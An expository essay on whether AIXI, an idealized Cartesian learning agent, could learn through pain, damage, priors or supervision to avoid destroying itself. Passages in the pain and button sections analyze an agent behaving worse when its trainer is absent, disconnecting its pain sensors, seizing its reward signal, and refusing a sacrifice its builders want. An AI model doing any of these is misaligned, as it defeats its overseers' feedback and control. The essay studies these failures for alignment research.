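# Whether experience or priors can teach a Cartesian agent to avoid self-destruction

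## The agent, its boundary and the charge that it would destroy itself

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 to formalize how a machine with unlimited computing power should act in a world it knows nothing about. Nobody can build AIXI, because it requires more computation than any computer could carry out. Theorists use it as an upper limit, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls it the best understood limit of machine intelligence. Researchers have also built rough approximations. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes one that learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

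AIXI models its surroundings as separate from itself, as a player is separate from a board game. The surroundings receive its actions and return observations and rewards. AIXI has no hypothesis in which its own computation is part of those surroundings and can be broken. Critics call such an agent Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are different substances. They have long argued that a Cartesian agent with a real body would eventually destroy it, and their usual example is an agent that drops an anvil on its own hardware. Defenders reply that experience or priors could teach the agent to avoid this.

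### How AIXI chooses

The agent and its environment interact in a loop. At each time step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a percept made up of an observation and a numerical reward. Hutter illustrates this with a humanoid robot, something like Honda's ASIMO, controlled by AIXI. The robot observes camera images and microphone signals, and its actions drive a loudspeaker and the motors in its limbs. Its reward combines the condition of its battery and body parts with praise or punishment from a teacher.

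*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) formalizes the agent and its environment. A history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every history, and mathematically the agent is its policy. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible sequence of percepts, given a sequence of actions.

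If the agent knew which environment it was in, choosing well would be a matter of calculation. AIXI does not know, so it starts from a hypothesis class, meaning the set of environments to which it gives some probability. Its class contains every computable environment: every world, with every rule for handing out rewards, that a computer program could generate. The starting probabilities come from the universal prior, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Under this prior an environment's weight falls by half for every extra bit in its shortest description, so simple worlds start out far ahead of complicated ones. In symbols:

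$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} V_{\xi}^{\pi}, \qquad \text{where} \quad \xi(e_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t})$$

$\mathcal{M}$ is the hypothesis class, $\nu$ is one environment in it, and $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\nu$. The letters $a$ and $e$ stand for actions and percepts from step 1 to step $t$. The mixture $\xi$ is a weighted sum of all the environments' predictions. $V_{\xi}^{\pi}$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ when percepts come from that mixture, and the left-hand side selects the policy that maximizes it. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) likewise defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment.

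"Discounted" means that later rewards count for less. A common scheme multiplies a reward by 0.99 for each step of delay, so a reward a hundred steps away is worth about 37 per cent of the same reward now. Hutter's simplest version leaves out discounting and adds up rewards over a fixed lifetime. Genewein and colleagues point out that no scheme is uniquely right for tasks without an end, so somebody has to choose one. The choice affects how much reward an agent loses by a fatal act. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent discounts by one per cent a step. If a fatal act brings the full reward once and then nothing for ever, the agent loses 99 per cent of what it could have had. An agent that cared only about the next two steps would lose half.

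Learning happens through the weights. Take two environments, one with a shortest description of 10 bits and the other of 13. The first starts with eight times the weight of the second. Now suppose that at every step the longer one predicts the percept with certainty, while the shorter one gives it a probability of one half. After three steps the two are level, and after the fourth the longer one is ahead. The prior is therefore a head start that evidence can overturn, provided that the evidence arrives. (Description length depends somewhat on the choice of programming language. Any universal language can imitate any other at the cost of a fixed-length interpreter, which makes little difference in the limit but can make a real one early on.)

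AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Genewein and colleagues state that AIXI does not get the highest reward in each individual environment. An agent could therefore be optimal in this sense and still destroy itself in the environment where it actually runs.

### The boundary

Two features of the definition make AIXI Cartesian, and both go deeper than its lack of information about its body.

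*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) describes the environment as a machine that receives the agent's actions on its input tape and writes observations and rewards on its output tape. Every hypothesis treats the actions as a free input and contains no account of where they come from. During learning, an environment gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the percepts *given* the actions, and it never has to predict an action. During planning, AIXI works out the value of an action by assuming that its own policy will go on selecting the best available action at every later step. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) likewise describes the dualism as the agent's assumption that its policy is fixed, so that nothing in the environment can overwrite it, even though the actions it selects depend on what it perceives.

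The other feature is that AIXI is uncomputable. To weigh all programs against the evidence, it would have to determine which of them go on producing output and which get stuck, and no algorithm can do that in general. The environments it considers are lower semicomputable, which means a program can approximate their probabilities from below, getting steadily closer. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI itself is not lower semicomputable, so it falls outside the class of environments it considers. AIXI therefore has no exact hypothesis for a world that contains a working AIXI, and theorems about Bayesian agents that assume the true environment is in the class do not apply there.

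A version of AIXI without the infinities would still have these problems. Hutter defined a computable relative, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs limited to length *l* and time *t* per step. But searching through all of those programs takes AIXI*tl* far beyond the limits it sets for them, so it is still too big for its own hypothesis class, as *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) observes. Even if some version did fit, its actions would still enter every hypothesis as a free input.

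*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the contrast with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he never has to think about himself, and he can treat himself as an indivisible atom that the game cannot alter. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff as the rest of it, so she can modify her own parts, and other things can damage them. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei, but a robot with a processor in its chest is in Emmy's position.

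AIXI can still learn about its hardware. If the robot walks past a mirror or reads its own technical manual, it can form excellent hypotheses about the metal box in its torso. Bensinger argues that even if AIXI had a scanner that read out the state of its own transistors, and could predict what the scanner would show, it would still assume that its future actions will result from correct reasoning on intact memories, because that assumption is built into its definition.

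### The anvil

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the same institute, argued that this would end badly. The encyclopedia entry *Anvil Problem*, on the AI Alignment Forum, quotes his claim that AIXI and AIXI*tl* would eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". He reasons that neither can conceive of an outside event changing the structure of its own computation.

Rob Bensinger illustrated the claim with a story. In it, somebody finds a source of unlimited computing power and builds AIXI, rewarding it for scientific discoveries. AIXI proves better at science than any human, and its impressed builders let it do what it wants, including choosing which experiments to run. It soon drops an anvil on its own head to see what will happen.

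Bensinger says that what the agent expects to happen when it destroys itself depends on its past. If all its experience comes from a laboratory, it will probably expect to go on seeing the laboratory. If it has noticed grit on its camera lens, it might expect that smashing the camera will clear the view. It might even predict that it could lift heavier things once its clumsy body was out of the way. Bensinger offers these as guesses about an agent nobody has run. His point is that each is a prediction about the next percept, which is the kind of prediction AIXI is set up to make.

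AIXI would not drop the anvil merely "to see what happens", though. Genewein and colleagues stress that it explores only when it expects the information to increase its later reward, and that it stops exploring once it is sure enough about its environment. Yudkowsky's argument gives AIXI such a motive: it drops the anvil to test a hypothesis on which the result would be rewarding. So the charge requires more than a missing concept of death. When it chooses, AIXI must also rate dropping the anvil above every other action available to it. The boundary alone does not guarantee that. People cannot fully model their own brains either, yet most of them avoid destroying themselves.

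Bensinger treats this failure, which he calls immortalism, as one of several symptoms of Cartesianism. He also expects AIXI to seize control of its own reward signal and to neglect useful hardware upgrades. Those are separate problems, because an agent could do both and still protect its processor.

### What the agent has to get right

The dispute is about whether AIXI can come to assign dropping the anvil a lower value than some alternative. AIXI chooses actions by their value, so it can leave the anvil alone without believing that it is mortal. Xia, the fictional defender of AIXI in Bensinger's dialogue, argues that if the agent expects an event to bring no reward, it will avoid the event, whether or not it understands that the event is death. Martin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion mathematically, showing that an agent can handle death sensibly without explicitly representing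 it.

AIXI can avoid dropping the anvil without giving disaster most of the weight. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, values are scaled the same way, and the best safe action has a value of 0.6. Let $p$ be the total weight that AIXI currently gives to hypotheses on which the drop leads to zero reward from then on, and suppose the drop has an average value of 0.9 on all the other hypotheses. The value of the drop is then $(1-p) \times 0.9$, which is below 0.6 when $p$ is more than one third. If the average on the other hypotheses were 0.5, AIXI would leave the anvil alone even if $p$ were zero, because the safe action would still have a higher value.

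AIXI's class does contain hypotheses of the required kind. A program can model a computable environment in which, once the anvil lands, the screen goes black, the reward is zero, and no later action makes any difference. (Whether a program that simply stops producing output represents death is a separate question.) It is unclear how much weight such programs have when the agent is holding the anvil.

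The agent must assign a low value to fatal actions before it has taken one, so that value cannot depend on any experience of what fatal actions lead to. It must also cover dangers that nobody has pointed out. Bensinger wants the agent to understand the danger as well as avoid it. He doubts that an agent with the right fear for the wrong reason would stay safe in surroundings its builders had not foreseen, which seems a fair worry about any real machine. But caution alone is hard enough to achieve. In 2012, Hutter listed among the open questions about his robot whether self-preservation can be learned or whether at least parts of it must be innate.

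People on both sides of the argument have proposed four ways the agent might come to assign a low value to its own destruction. The first is pain. The builders could make the reward drop as the agent gets close to danger or suffers a minor injury, so that it learns to stay away. The second is damage that the agent survives. Engineers could stick a magnet on one of its fuses, let it notice that its right arm has slowed down, and leave it to work out what a heavier blow would do. Third, the designers could change the prior's starting probabilities, or the hypothesis class, so that the agent expects the worst from the destruction of its body before it has seen any evidence. Finally, teachers could steer the agent away from fatal actions during a long and sheltered childhood, as parents do with children.

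## Pain signals: punishing the approach to danger

In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia credits Hutter with a simple training method. A trainer watches the agent and presses a reward button when it does well and a punishment button when it does badly. If the agent starts to lift an anvil above its head, the trainer lowers its reward a little. If it plays near an active volcano, the trainer rewards it for each step away from the rim.

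The agent can learn to avoid danger without being told about death. Suppose AIXI normally earns a reward of 0.5 per step, and on its first walk towards the rim the reward falls to 0.4, then to 0.3. AIXI shifts weight from hypotheses that predicted a steady 0.5 to hypotheses that predicted lower reward near the rim. When it turns back and the reward recovers, those hypotheses gain more weight. After a few such walks, it expects less reward from any plan that leads to the rim, so it picks a different plan.

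This method would be impractical if the trainer had to attach a pain signal to every danger in the world. Xia argues that an agent that has met eight deadly things that hurt as they draw near will predict the ninth pretty well. The universal prior supports this claim. One program might store a list of eight dangers, each with its own penalty. Another might contain a single rule, that reward falls as the body gets close to something that could break it. Once the agent has a decent physical model of what breaks what, the rule is probably shorter than the list. A program that follows the rule but makes an exception for anvils needs extra bits to encode the exception. If the exception takes 20 bits, that program starts with about a millionth of the weight of the plain rule, so the agent will be wary of anvils before it has ever touched one.

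Bensinger accepts that AIXI would be superb at this sort of prediction, but he sees a problem with jobs that take the agent close to danger. Builders can punish a robot that is looking for a cure for cancer whenever it goes near a cliff, without hindering its work. A robot that rescues mountaineers has to work at the edge, where the right movement can be very close to a fatal one. His other objections are about what a punished agent learns.

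### What the trainer notices

A trainer who punishes the agent by pressing a button can only teach it to avoid what the trainer thinks is deadly. Suppose a colourless gas is slowly corroding the contacts of the robot's processor, and nobody in the laboratory knows that it can. AIXI may know more chemistry than its trainers and work out that the gas will wreck the processor. It will also work out that no trainer will press the button, so it will expect no punishment for staying in the gas.

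Two hypotheses fit the eight lessons equally well: that reward falls when the body is in danger, and that reward falls when a trainer believes it is. The second is true, since that is how the button works, and sooner or later the agent will see evidence for it, such as when the trainer dozes off or punishes the agent for approaching a rubber snake. A better learner will abandon the first hypothesis, which is the intended rule, sooner, so Xia's confidence in AIXI's powers of induction weakens her argument here.

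Any agent, Cartesian or not, can walk into a danger that nobody around it understands. Parents can warn children only about the dangers they know of, and most children survive. AIXI is odd because it could understand the physical danger perfectly well and still see no reason to avoid it.

Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, has defended a version of the proposal without the button. He has also worked on the other side of the question, trying with AIXI's inventor, Hutter, to prove formally that several of the alleged failures occur. Anyone who builds a real robot on AIXI's principles has to decide where its rewards come from. Wyeth suggests the builders could let sensors in the body lower the reward directly, as nerves do in people. They would not have to define for the agent which part of the world is its body. The agent would receive the signals long before it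 knew what they meant, and would learn to avoid their causes as its model of the world improved.

With built-in sensors, the pain signal doesn't depend on the trainer's judgment once the robot is running. It still depends on the builders' foresight, because they choose what to measure, and a robot without a corrosion sensor will get no pain signal from corrosive gas. Sensors for heat and strain react to contact, so they give no warning of an anvil hanging overhead or the edge of a cliff. The builders could add a device that recognizes these dangers, but they would then be relying on a list of known dangers again. Otherwise the agent has to extrapolate. It loses a little reward when it steps off a kerb and more when it falls off a table, so a simple law connecting height with pain would predict much more at the bottom of a cliff. Whether that prediction deters the agent depends on how severe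 the predicted pain is and how long it lasts.

### The arithmetic of the cliff

Bensinger worries that the agent will learn to fear small, temporary punishments. Suppose it suspects that a large reward lies at the bottom of a cliff. It could test this by jumping, and nothing in its training has taught it to fear getting zero reward forever.

Some numbers make it possible to check this. With rewards from 0 to 1 and a discount of one per cent a step, as before, a steady reward of $r$ for ever is worth $r/(1-0.99) = 100r$. The agent now earns 0.5 a step, and staying on top of the cliff is worth 50. It gives a probability $q$ to a jackpot of 1 a step below. If there is no jackpot, it expects life to go on as before. Its value for jumping is

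$$100q + 50(1-q) = 50 + 50q,$$

which is more than 50 for any $q$ above zero. Now take an agent that knows the fall is fatal unless the jackpot is real. It gets nothing in the other case, so it values the jump at $100q$ and jumps only if $q$ is more than one half.

To stop the Cartesian agent from jumping, the builders need it to expect a penalty after the jump. The penalty must cancel the $50q$ by which jumping beats staying.

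| Probability of the jackpot | Staying | Jumping, if life is expected to go on | Jumping, if the fall is otherwise fatal | Expected penalty that makes the first agent indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50 | 50.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 55 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 75 | 50 | 25 |

An expected penalty of 25 makes the two agents make the same choice at every value of $q$. A much smaller penalty is enough when $q$ is tiny. If $q$ is one in a thousand, the penalty need only be 0.05, a tenth of the agent's reward for a single step, and any ordinary expectation of a hard landing would be at least that large.

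This weakens Bensinger's objection somewhat. An agent that weighs hypotheses by simplicity has little reason to think a heap of reward at the foot of a cliff is likely. If it thought an equally large loss (a reward of 0 a step instead of 1) was just as likely, the two possibilities would cancel out and it would have no reason to jump. But the example does show that the agent has very little protection when it expects no pain. An agent that knows about death will refuse to jump for a jackpot with a probability of 40 per cent, while a Cartesian agent that expects no pain would jump for one with a probability of one in a billion.

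The pain also has to last. Suppose the agent expects a period of zero reward after the landing, whatever lies below, and then a recovery. Ten steps of zero reward would deter it only while $q$ is below about 11 per cent. Deterring it for $q$ up to one half would take about 40 steps. But every punishment the agent has received has ended, so its experience may not lead it to expect such long ones.

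Xia first proposes punishments that rise without limit as the agent nears the edge. Bensinger replies that infinite punishments would create a version of Pascal's wager, in which an absurdly improbable hypothesis determines every decision because its stakes are unlimited. Xia then proposes a punishment that is very large but finite. Bensinger thinks it might have to be about as large as all the reward the agent could ever collect, and that fear of it might then dominate everything the agent does. In this example that total would be 100, four times the penalty needed. An expected penalty of more than 50 would already make the agent refuse a jump it knew to be safe and certain to pay the jackpot. So Bensinger is right that the penalty could easily be too large, though he seems to overstate how large it has to be.

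Punishing an agent on the way to the cliff is a poor substitute for a penalty after the jump. Suppose the agent loses 0.3 in reward on each of the last ten steps to the edge. An agent that plans the trip from a distance counts this loss, about 2.9 after discounting, and sets out only if $q$ is above roughly 6 per cent. But an agent already at the edge, such as a rescue robot whose job takes it there, has lost the 2.9 whatever it does next, so the punishment no longer deters it from jumping.

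Penalizing the agent for being near the edge can make it jump even when it expects no jackpot, because it is also penalized on the way back. Ten punished steps on the way home reduce the value of retreating to about 47. Jumping takes the agent out of the punished zone at once, so if it expects ordinary life to go on below, jumping is still worth 50.

The punishments give the agent evidence about what lies past the edge. Its reward fell with every step towards the drop, so the simplest prediction may be that reward keeps falling beyond it. But the agent has also met hot stoves and busy roads, and the pain stopped once it got past each of them. Which pattern AIXI would extend depends on details of its history that nobody has specified.

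### When the trainer goes home

The button has another weakness, and I would not expect a clever learner to miss it.

AIXI sees the trainer's hand move towards the button just before each punishment, and suspects that it would not be punished if the hand were out of the way. When the trainer leaves, it can test this by walking to the edge of the cliff. Bensinger points out that the test will confirm the suspicion. From then on, the agent has no reason to expect a penalty when it is alone, so any $q$ above zero is again enough for it to jump.

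Sensors in the body can work around the clock, which is the best argument for Wyeth's version, but their owner can switch them off. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on why pain has to be unpleasant, describes the physician Paul Brand's attempt to build artificial pain for people who could no longer feel pain because of leprosy or diabetes. His team made gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and warned the wearer of damage. The patients ignored the warnings because stopping was a nuisance and carrying on brought an immediate benefit. Brand's team then added electric shocks, but patients switched the device off before doing something dangerous and switched it on again afterwards.

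If the builders route the pain signal through AIXI's reward and not just its observations, AIXI could not ignore it the way the patients ignored the warnings. But once AIXI worked out what the sensors do, it would have a motive to disconnect them. The builders could put the sensors out of reach or make tampering with them painful too, but they would have to hope that the agent never found a way around either measure.

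### Reward shaping

Engineers who train learning machines often add extra rewards to guide a beginner, a practice called reward shaping. These rewards can accidentally encourage an agent to stay near danger. Suppose the trainer gives the agent a reward of 0.1 for each step away from the volcano's rim but forgets to penalize steps toward it. The agent can then keep collecting rewards by pacing back and forth near the crater. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* quotes a similar warning, based on an example by the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, that an agent rewarded for escaping injury would seek out danger so that it could enjoy returning to safety.

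Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs of this sort to the form of the extra rewards, and found a form that avoids them. They worked with Markov decision processes, which are models of a task as a set of states where the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from $s$ to a new state $s'$, it receives an extra reward, which the lecture notes *Inverse RL* write as

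$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, 0.99 in the cliff example. Ng and his colleagues proved that adding rewards of this form never changes which policies are best.

To see why, give the meadow on top of the cliff a potential of 0 and the edge a potential of −0.4. Stepping up to the edge costs the agent 0.396. Stepping back earns it 0.4, which is worth 0.396 when it comes one step later, so the round trip brings neither profit nor loss. The same cancellation happens along any path. If the potentials are bounded and the agent goes on for ever, the discounted extra rewards add up to

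$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The total depends only on where the agent started. Nothing it does can change it, so the extra rewards cannot make one policy better than another. (AIXI's hypotheses are more general than Markov decision processes, but the sum works just as well if each $s$ stands for the agent's entire history.)

At the cliff, this means that if the ground below also has a potential of 0, jumping earns the agent the same 0.4 as stepping back. The designer might try giving the ground a very low potential, so that landing hurts badly. But the formula then gives the agent a small positive reward at every later step, and over an endless future these rewards exactly cancel the pain. The pain would deter an agent that expected its rewards to stop at the landing, but such an agent already has a good reason not to jump.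 Once the Cartesian agent has learned how the extra rewards work, it expects the later ones to make up for the pain and jumps anyway.

Shaping of this kind can still help an inexperienced agent. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora studied learners that keep a running estimate of how much reward follows from each action in each state. He proved that giving such a learner potential-based rewards leads to the same updates as changing its starting estimates instead. The pain works like an initial estimate of the cliff's danger, which later experience can revise. AIXI does not keep a table of estimates, so the result does not apply to it directly, but it suggests that this sort of pain belongs with the proposals to build caution into the prior.

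A designer who wants pain to change the agent's final decision must therefore use another form, such as a fixed penalty for going over the edge. Ng and his colleagues proved that any other form can make the agent worse at its original task, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later identified all the reward changes that are harmless in a given task. A deterrent against jumping is meant to change the agent's choice, so it cannot be harmless in that sense. It gives the agent a slightly different goal, and the builders have to hope that this changes its behaviour only where they want it to. V_V, a commenter on Bensinger's essay, gives the example of a spacecraft that could save the Earth by crashing into an asteroid. The builders would want it to crash, but an agent that always avoided its own destruction would refuse.

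### Souls and anvils

Wyeth reports that Hutter has always insisted in conversation that AIXI would leave the anvil alone. Hutter's reason is that dualism has not been much of a problem for humans, since for most of history people believed they had immaterial souls and mostly got along fine. This argument has little to do with buttons or potentials.

This is a good argument as far as it goes. A false theory of the self is not enough to make an agent destroy its body, since people held such theories long before anyone discovered neurons and most of them did not kill themselves. Bensinger compares AIXI with people who accept that damage to part of the brain impairs the mind, yet think that destroying all of it frees the mind. By the figures in the cliff example, someone who firmly believes in paradise has a high $q$ and would be expected to jump, but most such believers do not.

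Commenters on Bensinger's essay debated why such believers don't jump. V_V thought that they don't really act on the belief, and that even suicide bombers usually have political or personal motives. Lumifer replied that most religions with a heaven explicitly forbid suicide and promise something worse than heaven to anyone who tries it. This penalty comes at the right point, after the jump. It also lasts and doesn't require a trainer to be present.

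V_V was not persuaded, because believers also wear helmets where heavy things might fall on them, go to hospital when they are ill, and spend a lot of money on staying alive, none of which a ban on suicide requires. V_V suspected that the ban was there to reconcile the belief they profess, that death is a release, with the one they act on, that death is awful. If so, the comparison does not help AIXI much, because AIXI has only one set of weights and acts on it.

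A third commenter, Gunnar Zarncke, attributed the caution to a great deal of physical, psychological and social feedback, which makes suicide rare but not unthinkable. He saw no reason builders couldn't give AIXI comparable training. His explanation seems the most plausible of the three, at least for everyday risks. People pull a hand off a hot stove because it hurts, whatever they believe about the soul. But if pain explains the caution, Hutter's example only covers dualists who feel it, and we can't use it to predict how dualists without pain would fare.

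### People who feel no pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain. The best documented form of the condition, congenital insensitivity to pain with anhidrosis, also prevents sweating. According to *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis*, the medical literature contains fewer than 300 rigorously documented cases.

*Clinical and genetic characteristics of three patients with congenital insensitivity to pain* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) describes three Korean patients and combines them with 178 from earlier publications. Of the 181 patients, 75 per cent injured themselves, typically by biting their tongues or fingers. Sixty-four per cent had broken bones or deformed joints, and 24 per cent had severe or recurrent infections. These figures may be too low, because the researchers counted a symptom as absent when a publication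 did not mention it. One of the Korean boys dislocated his hip jumping off a table at the age of two, but kept moving his legs as if nothing had happened. He had infections for years afterwards, and at sixteen an infection of the spine left him unable to walk.

The dental study cites earlier estimates that nearly 20 per cent of these children died before the age of three, and notes that early diagnosis and close supervision have since improved their chances considerably. *Hereditary sensory autonomic neuropathy presenting as bifid deformity to the tongue* adds that patients with severe forms rarely reach adulthood, because of complications from injuries and fractures. Missing pain does not account for every early death, though. *Hereditary sensory and autonomic neuropathies* explains that patients who cannot sweat overheat and can develop extreme fevers.

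Intellectual disability could also account for some of the injuries. Three quarters of the patients whom Cho and colleagues counted had one, so cases without one are more informative. *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* describes a Turkish boy with a different genetic form of the condition, whose comprehension was normal at eighteen months. He had already suffered burns from hot liquid without apparent pain, and he bit himself and knocked his head hard enough to fracture his skull several times. The third Korean patient had normal intelligence and some remaining sensation, and she never deliberately hurt herself. At seven she wrenched her ankle, and she went to hospital a week later because the foot was still swollen. The doctors found a fracture, and she needed several operations.

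The girl's and the boy's cases suggest that pain protects children in at least two ways. It stops small children from deliberately doing harmful things, and it makes older ones look after injuries they would otherwise forget. The case report *Congenital insensitivity to pain and anhidrosis* attributes many of the patients' wounds to curiosity, which is close to AIXI dropping an anvil on its head to see what happens. The parallel is imperfect, since a child may poke at a wound merely because the result is interesting, and AIXI would not.

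*When Pain Cannot Protect* (Rangith, 2026) describes an adult case, a woman in her early twenties who had never felt pain and whose self-harm became severe enough for compulsory admission to a psychiatric ward. Rangith argues that the usual ways of assessing risk in hospital rely on the assumption that pain deters self-harm. The patient also had a personality disorder and had harmed herself since early life, so her case is weak evidence of what the lack of pain would do by itself.

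Pain that fades quickly seems to give partial protection. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* mentions an Italian family, the Marsilis, whose mutation lets them feel pain only briefly. They break bones and have scars, but they avoid the worst injuries of people who feel no pain. One family is weak evidence, but the cliff example also suggests that a punishment that ends too soon would protect only partially.

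### Whether a well-informed agent needs pain

The medical evidence is a fair answer to Hutter's argument as Wyeth reports it, but if anything it supports the proposal to give AIXI pain. Peterdjones, a commenter on Bensinger's essay, argued directly for that proposal. He wrote that pain is imperfect but good enough to train most people out of suicidal stupidity, and that an AIXI that destroyed itself anyway would only be a waste of money. Bensinger replied that pain does not stop people from texting while driving or drinking too much, and that human pain has a long evolutionary history, while a Cartesian machine would need a lot of improvised supervision and punishment from its owners. Peterdjones answered that people could reduce such risks further if they were willing to pay for it, and that an acceptable rate of accidents would be enough for a machine too.

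Peterdjones and Bensinger apply different standards. Peterdjones wants a robot that seldom breaks. Bensinger wants to know why it breaks, because he thinks an agent with a faulty prior will keep making a certain kind of mistake however much it learns. A robot could meet Peterdjones's standard without meeting Bensinger's.

Wyeth takes a position between the two. He thinks that some form of pain would be wise, and that without it the engineers would have to keep AIXI from damaging itself until it had learned enough to look after its own hardware. After that, he expects a sufficiently intelligent and single-minded agent to protect itself without pain sensors. In a comment under Bensinger's essay, he gives Hutter's view that the agent would gain this knowledge by watching itself act through its own camera and building a model of its hardware from what it saw.

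Something like this happens with people. *Phenotypes of a toddler with hereditary sensory and autonomic neuropathy type IV* reports on a boy whose doctors diagnosed him at seventeen months and told his parents what to look out for. At the two-year follow-up he was harming himself less and had no painless fractures. His parents' knowledge had partly substituted for pain. Even *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, which argues that human beings cannot do without pain, allows that a superintelligent planner might. AIXI has none of the failings that the paper says make pain necessary for people, who plan badly, get distracted and discount the future when it suits them.

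But the parents of that toddler knew that an injury could cripple or kill him. An adult who feels no pain and checks her feet for wounds every evening knows the same about herself. To be as careful, Wyeth's painless agent must have learned from something other than pain that wrecking its hardware will reduce its reward. The obvious source is damage that impairs the agent without destroying it.

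## Survivable damage to sensors, motors and memory

An injured robot earns less reward even if nobody punishes it. If its camera breaks, it gets blank images and can't find the objects its trainers want it to fetch. If a motor in its arm burns out, it can still choose to lift a box, but the box will stay on the floor. Suppose the robot earns 0.5 a step with two working arms and 0.3 with one. With a discount of one per cent a step, permanently losing the use of an arm reduces its expected total reward from 50 to 30. In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia thinks this would be enough to teach AIXI that it must look after the body that houses its motors, since AIXI should easily learn that its actions achieve little when a motor is dead.

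Unlike a trainer's punishments, the loss from a burned-out motor lasts until somebody replaces the motor, and the builders don't have to foresee what will burn it out. But the agent won't learn to avoid damage if its reward doesn't depend on the broken part. If a trainer keeps rewarding a robot after its arm breaks, the robot has no reason to protect its arm. Worse, if the robot receives its rewards by radio and a knock would make the receiver repeat the last reward forever, AIXI has a reason to arrange a knock just after a high reward.

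### Watching the body at work

In a comment on Hutter's view, posted under Bensinger's essay, Wyeth compares an agent watching itself through its camera to a person who sees their own hand as they write and reads the words. A good model of its arm helps AIXI predict what the camera will show after each choice.

Ordinary robots already do something similar. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) describes a four-legged robot with a camera pointed at the ground. The robot learned to predict how its body would move from the camera images and its motor commands. The researchers replaced its right hind leg with a damaged one. A second network estimated the robot's real movement from the images alone, and the gap between this estimate and the prediction showed that something was wrong. The robot retrained its model until the two matched,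 then used the new model to walk forward on the damaged leg. According to *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026), this kind of self-modelling has helped legged robots and robot arms adapt to catastrophic damage.

So a machine can learn what an injury does to its body without any theory of the self, but in the leg experiment the computer that ran the model stayed intact. Wyeth makes a similar exception when he reports Hutter's view that the agent will model its hardware. He says the agent might not model the part that produces and stores its choices, which is the part the anvil would hit.

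### Scanners and magnets

One of Xia's two suggestions for teaching AIXI about its processor is a scanner that passes over the transistors and writes the state of each to the agent's input as a 0 or a 1. AIXI could learn which patterns appear when it moves its left arm and which appear when it solves an equation. But this only gives it correlations, which don't show what would happen if a transistor were missing.

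She also suggests the experiment with a magnet on a fuse. The engineers could repeat it with stronger magnets and other components until AIXI could predict which movement would be impaired and by how much. AIXI would then treat a falling anvil like a very strong magnet held to every fuse at once.

Does AIXI even have a hypothesis for this? Bensinger says that it cannot represent damage to its own reasoning. He invited comments from several AIXI researchers, and the first, an anonymous specialist, answered that it doesn't need to. Suppose that from step 718 onwards, choosing to raise the left arm raises the right arm instead. AIXI will believe that it chose the left arm, see the right arm go up, and conclude that the world now responds differently to that choice. This is just another environment. If $q$ is a program that turns a sequence of actions $a$ into percepts, $f$ is a rule that garbles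 the actions on their way out, and $g$ is a rule that garbles the percepts on their way in, the damaged world is

$$q'(a) = g\big(q(f(a))\big).$$

$q'$ is computable whenever all three of its parts are, so it belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class. The class can also represent total destruction. The specialist sees no real difference between an end to all observations and an endless black screen with a fixed reward.

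As the specialist notes, that fixed reward might be the worst possible or merely neutral. AIXI would assign no value to a black screen with a reward of 0 for ever, but it would value one with a reward of 0.5 for ever exactly as much as the robot's present life.

The specialist acknowledges that the argument covers only damage that a program can compute. AIXI's own choices are uncomputable, so the argument doesn't cover a fault that makes the robot perform AIXI's second-best action every time. The specialist replies that no computable agent could model uncomputable damage either. Burnt-out motors and weak fuses are computable kinds of damage, and for them the argument seems sound. It shows that AIXI can consider the right hypothesis, but not that AIXI will give it much weight.

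### One machine in every city

In a comment on Bensinger's essay, itaibn0 proposed a way for AIXI to experience the destruction of part of its hardware and survive. The agent runs on several machines in different places, which share all their data. Its input is the combined input of all the machines, with blanks for any that have stopped working. Losing one machine leaves the agent unable to see or act in that place. The proposal raises the question of whether such an agent would be careless about losing all of them.

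Another commenter, lmm, wasn't convinced. In lmm's example, the agent discovers that destroying a certain building in New York turns its picture of the city black and stops its equipment there from moving. The agent could infer that New York still exists and carries on as usual, so lmm asked how it would get from a blank picture to the conclusion that its goals were in danger. It might notice that its goals are easier to achieve in cities where such a building still stands, but lmm argued that it would then value the building only as it values a helpful ally.

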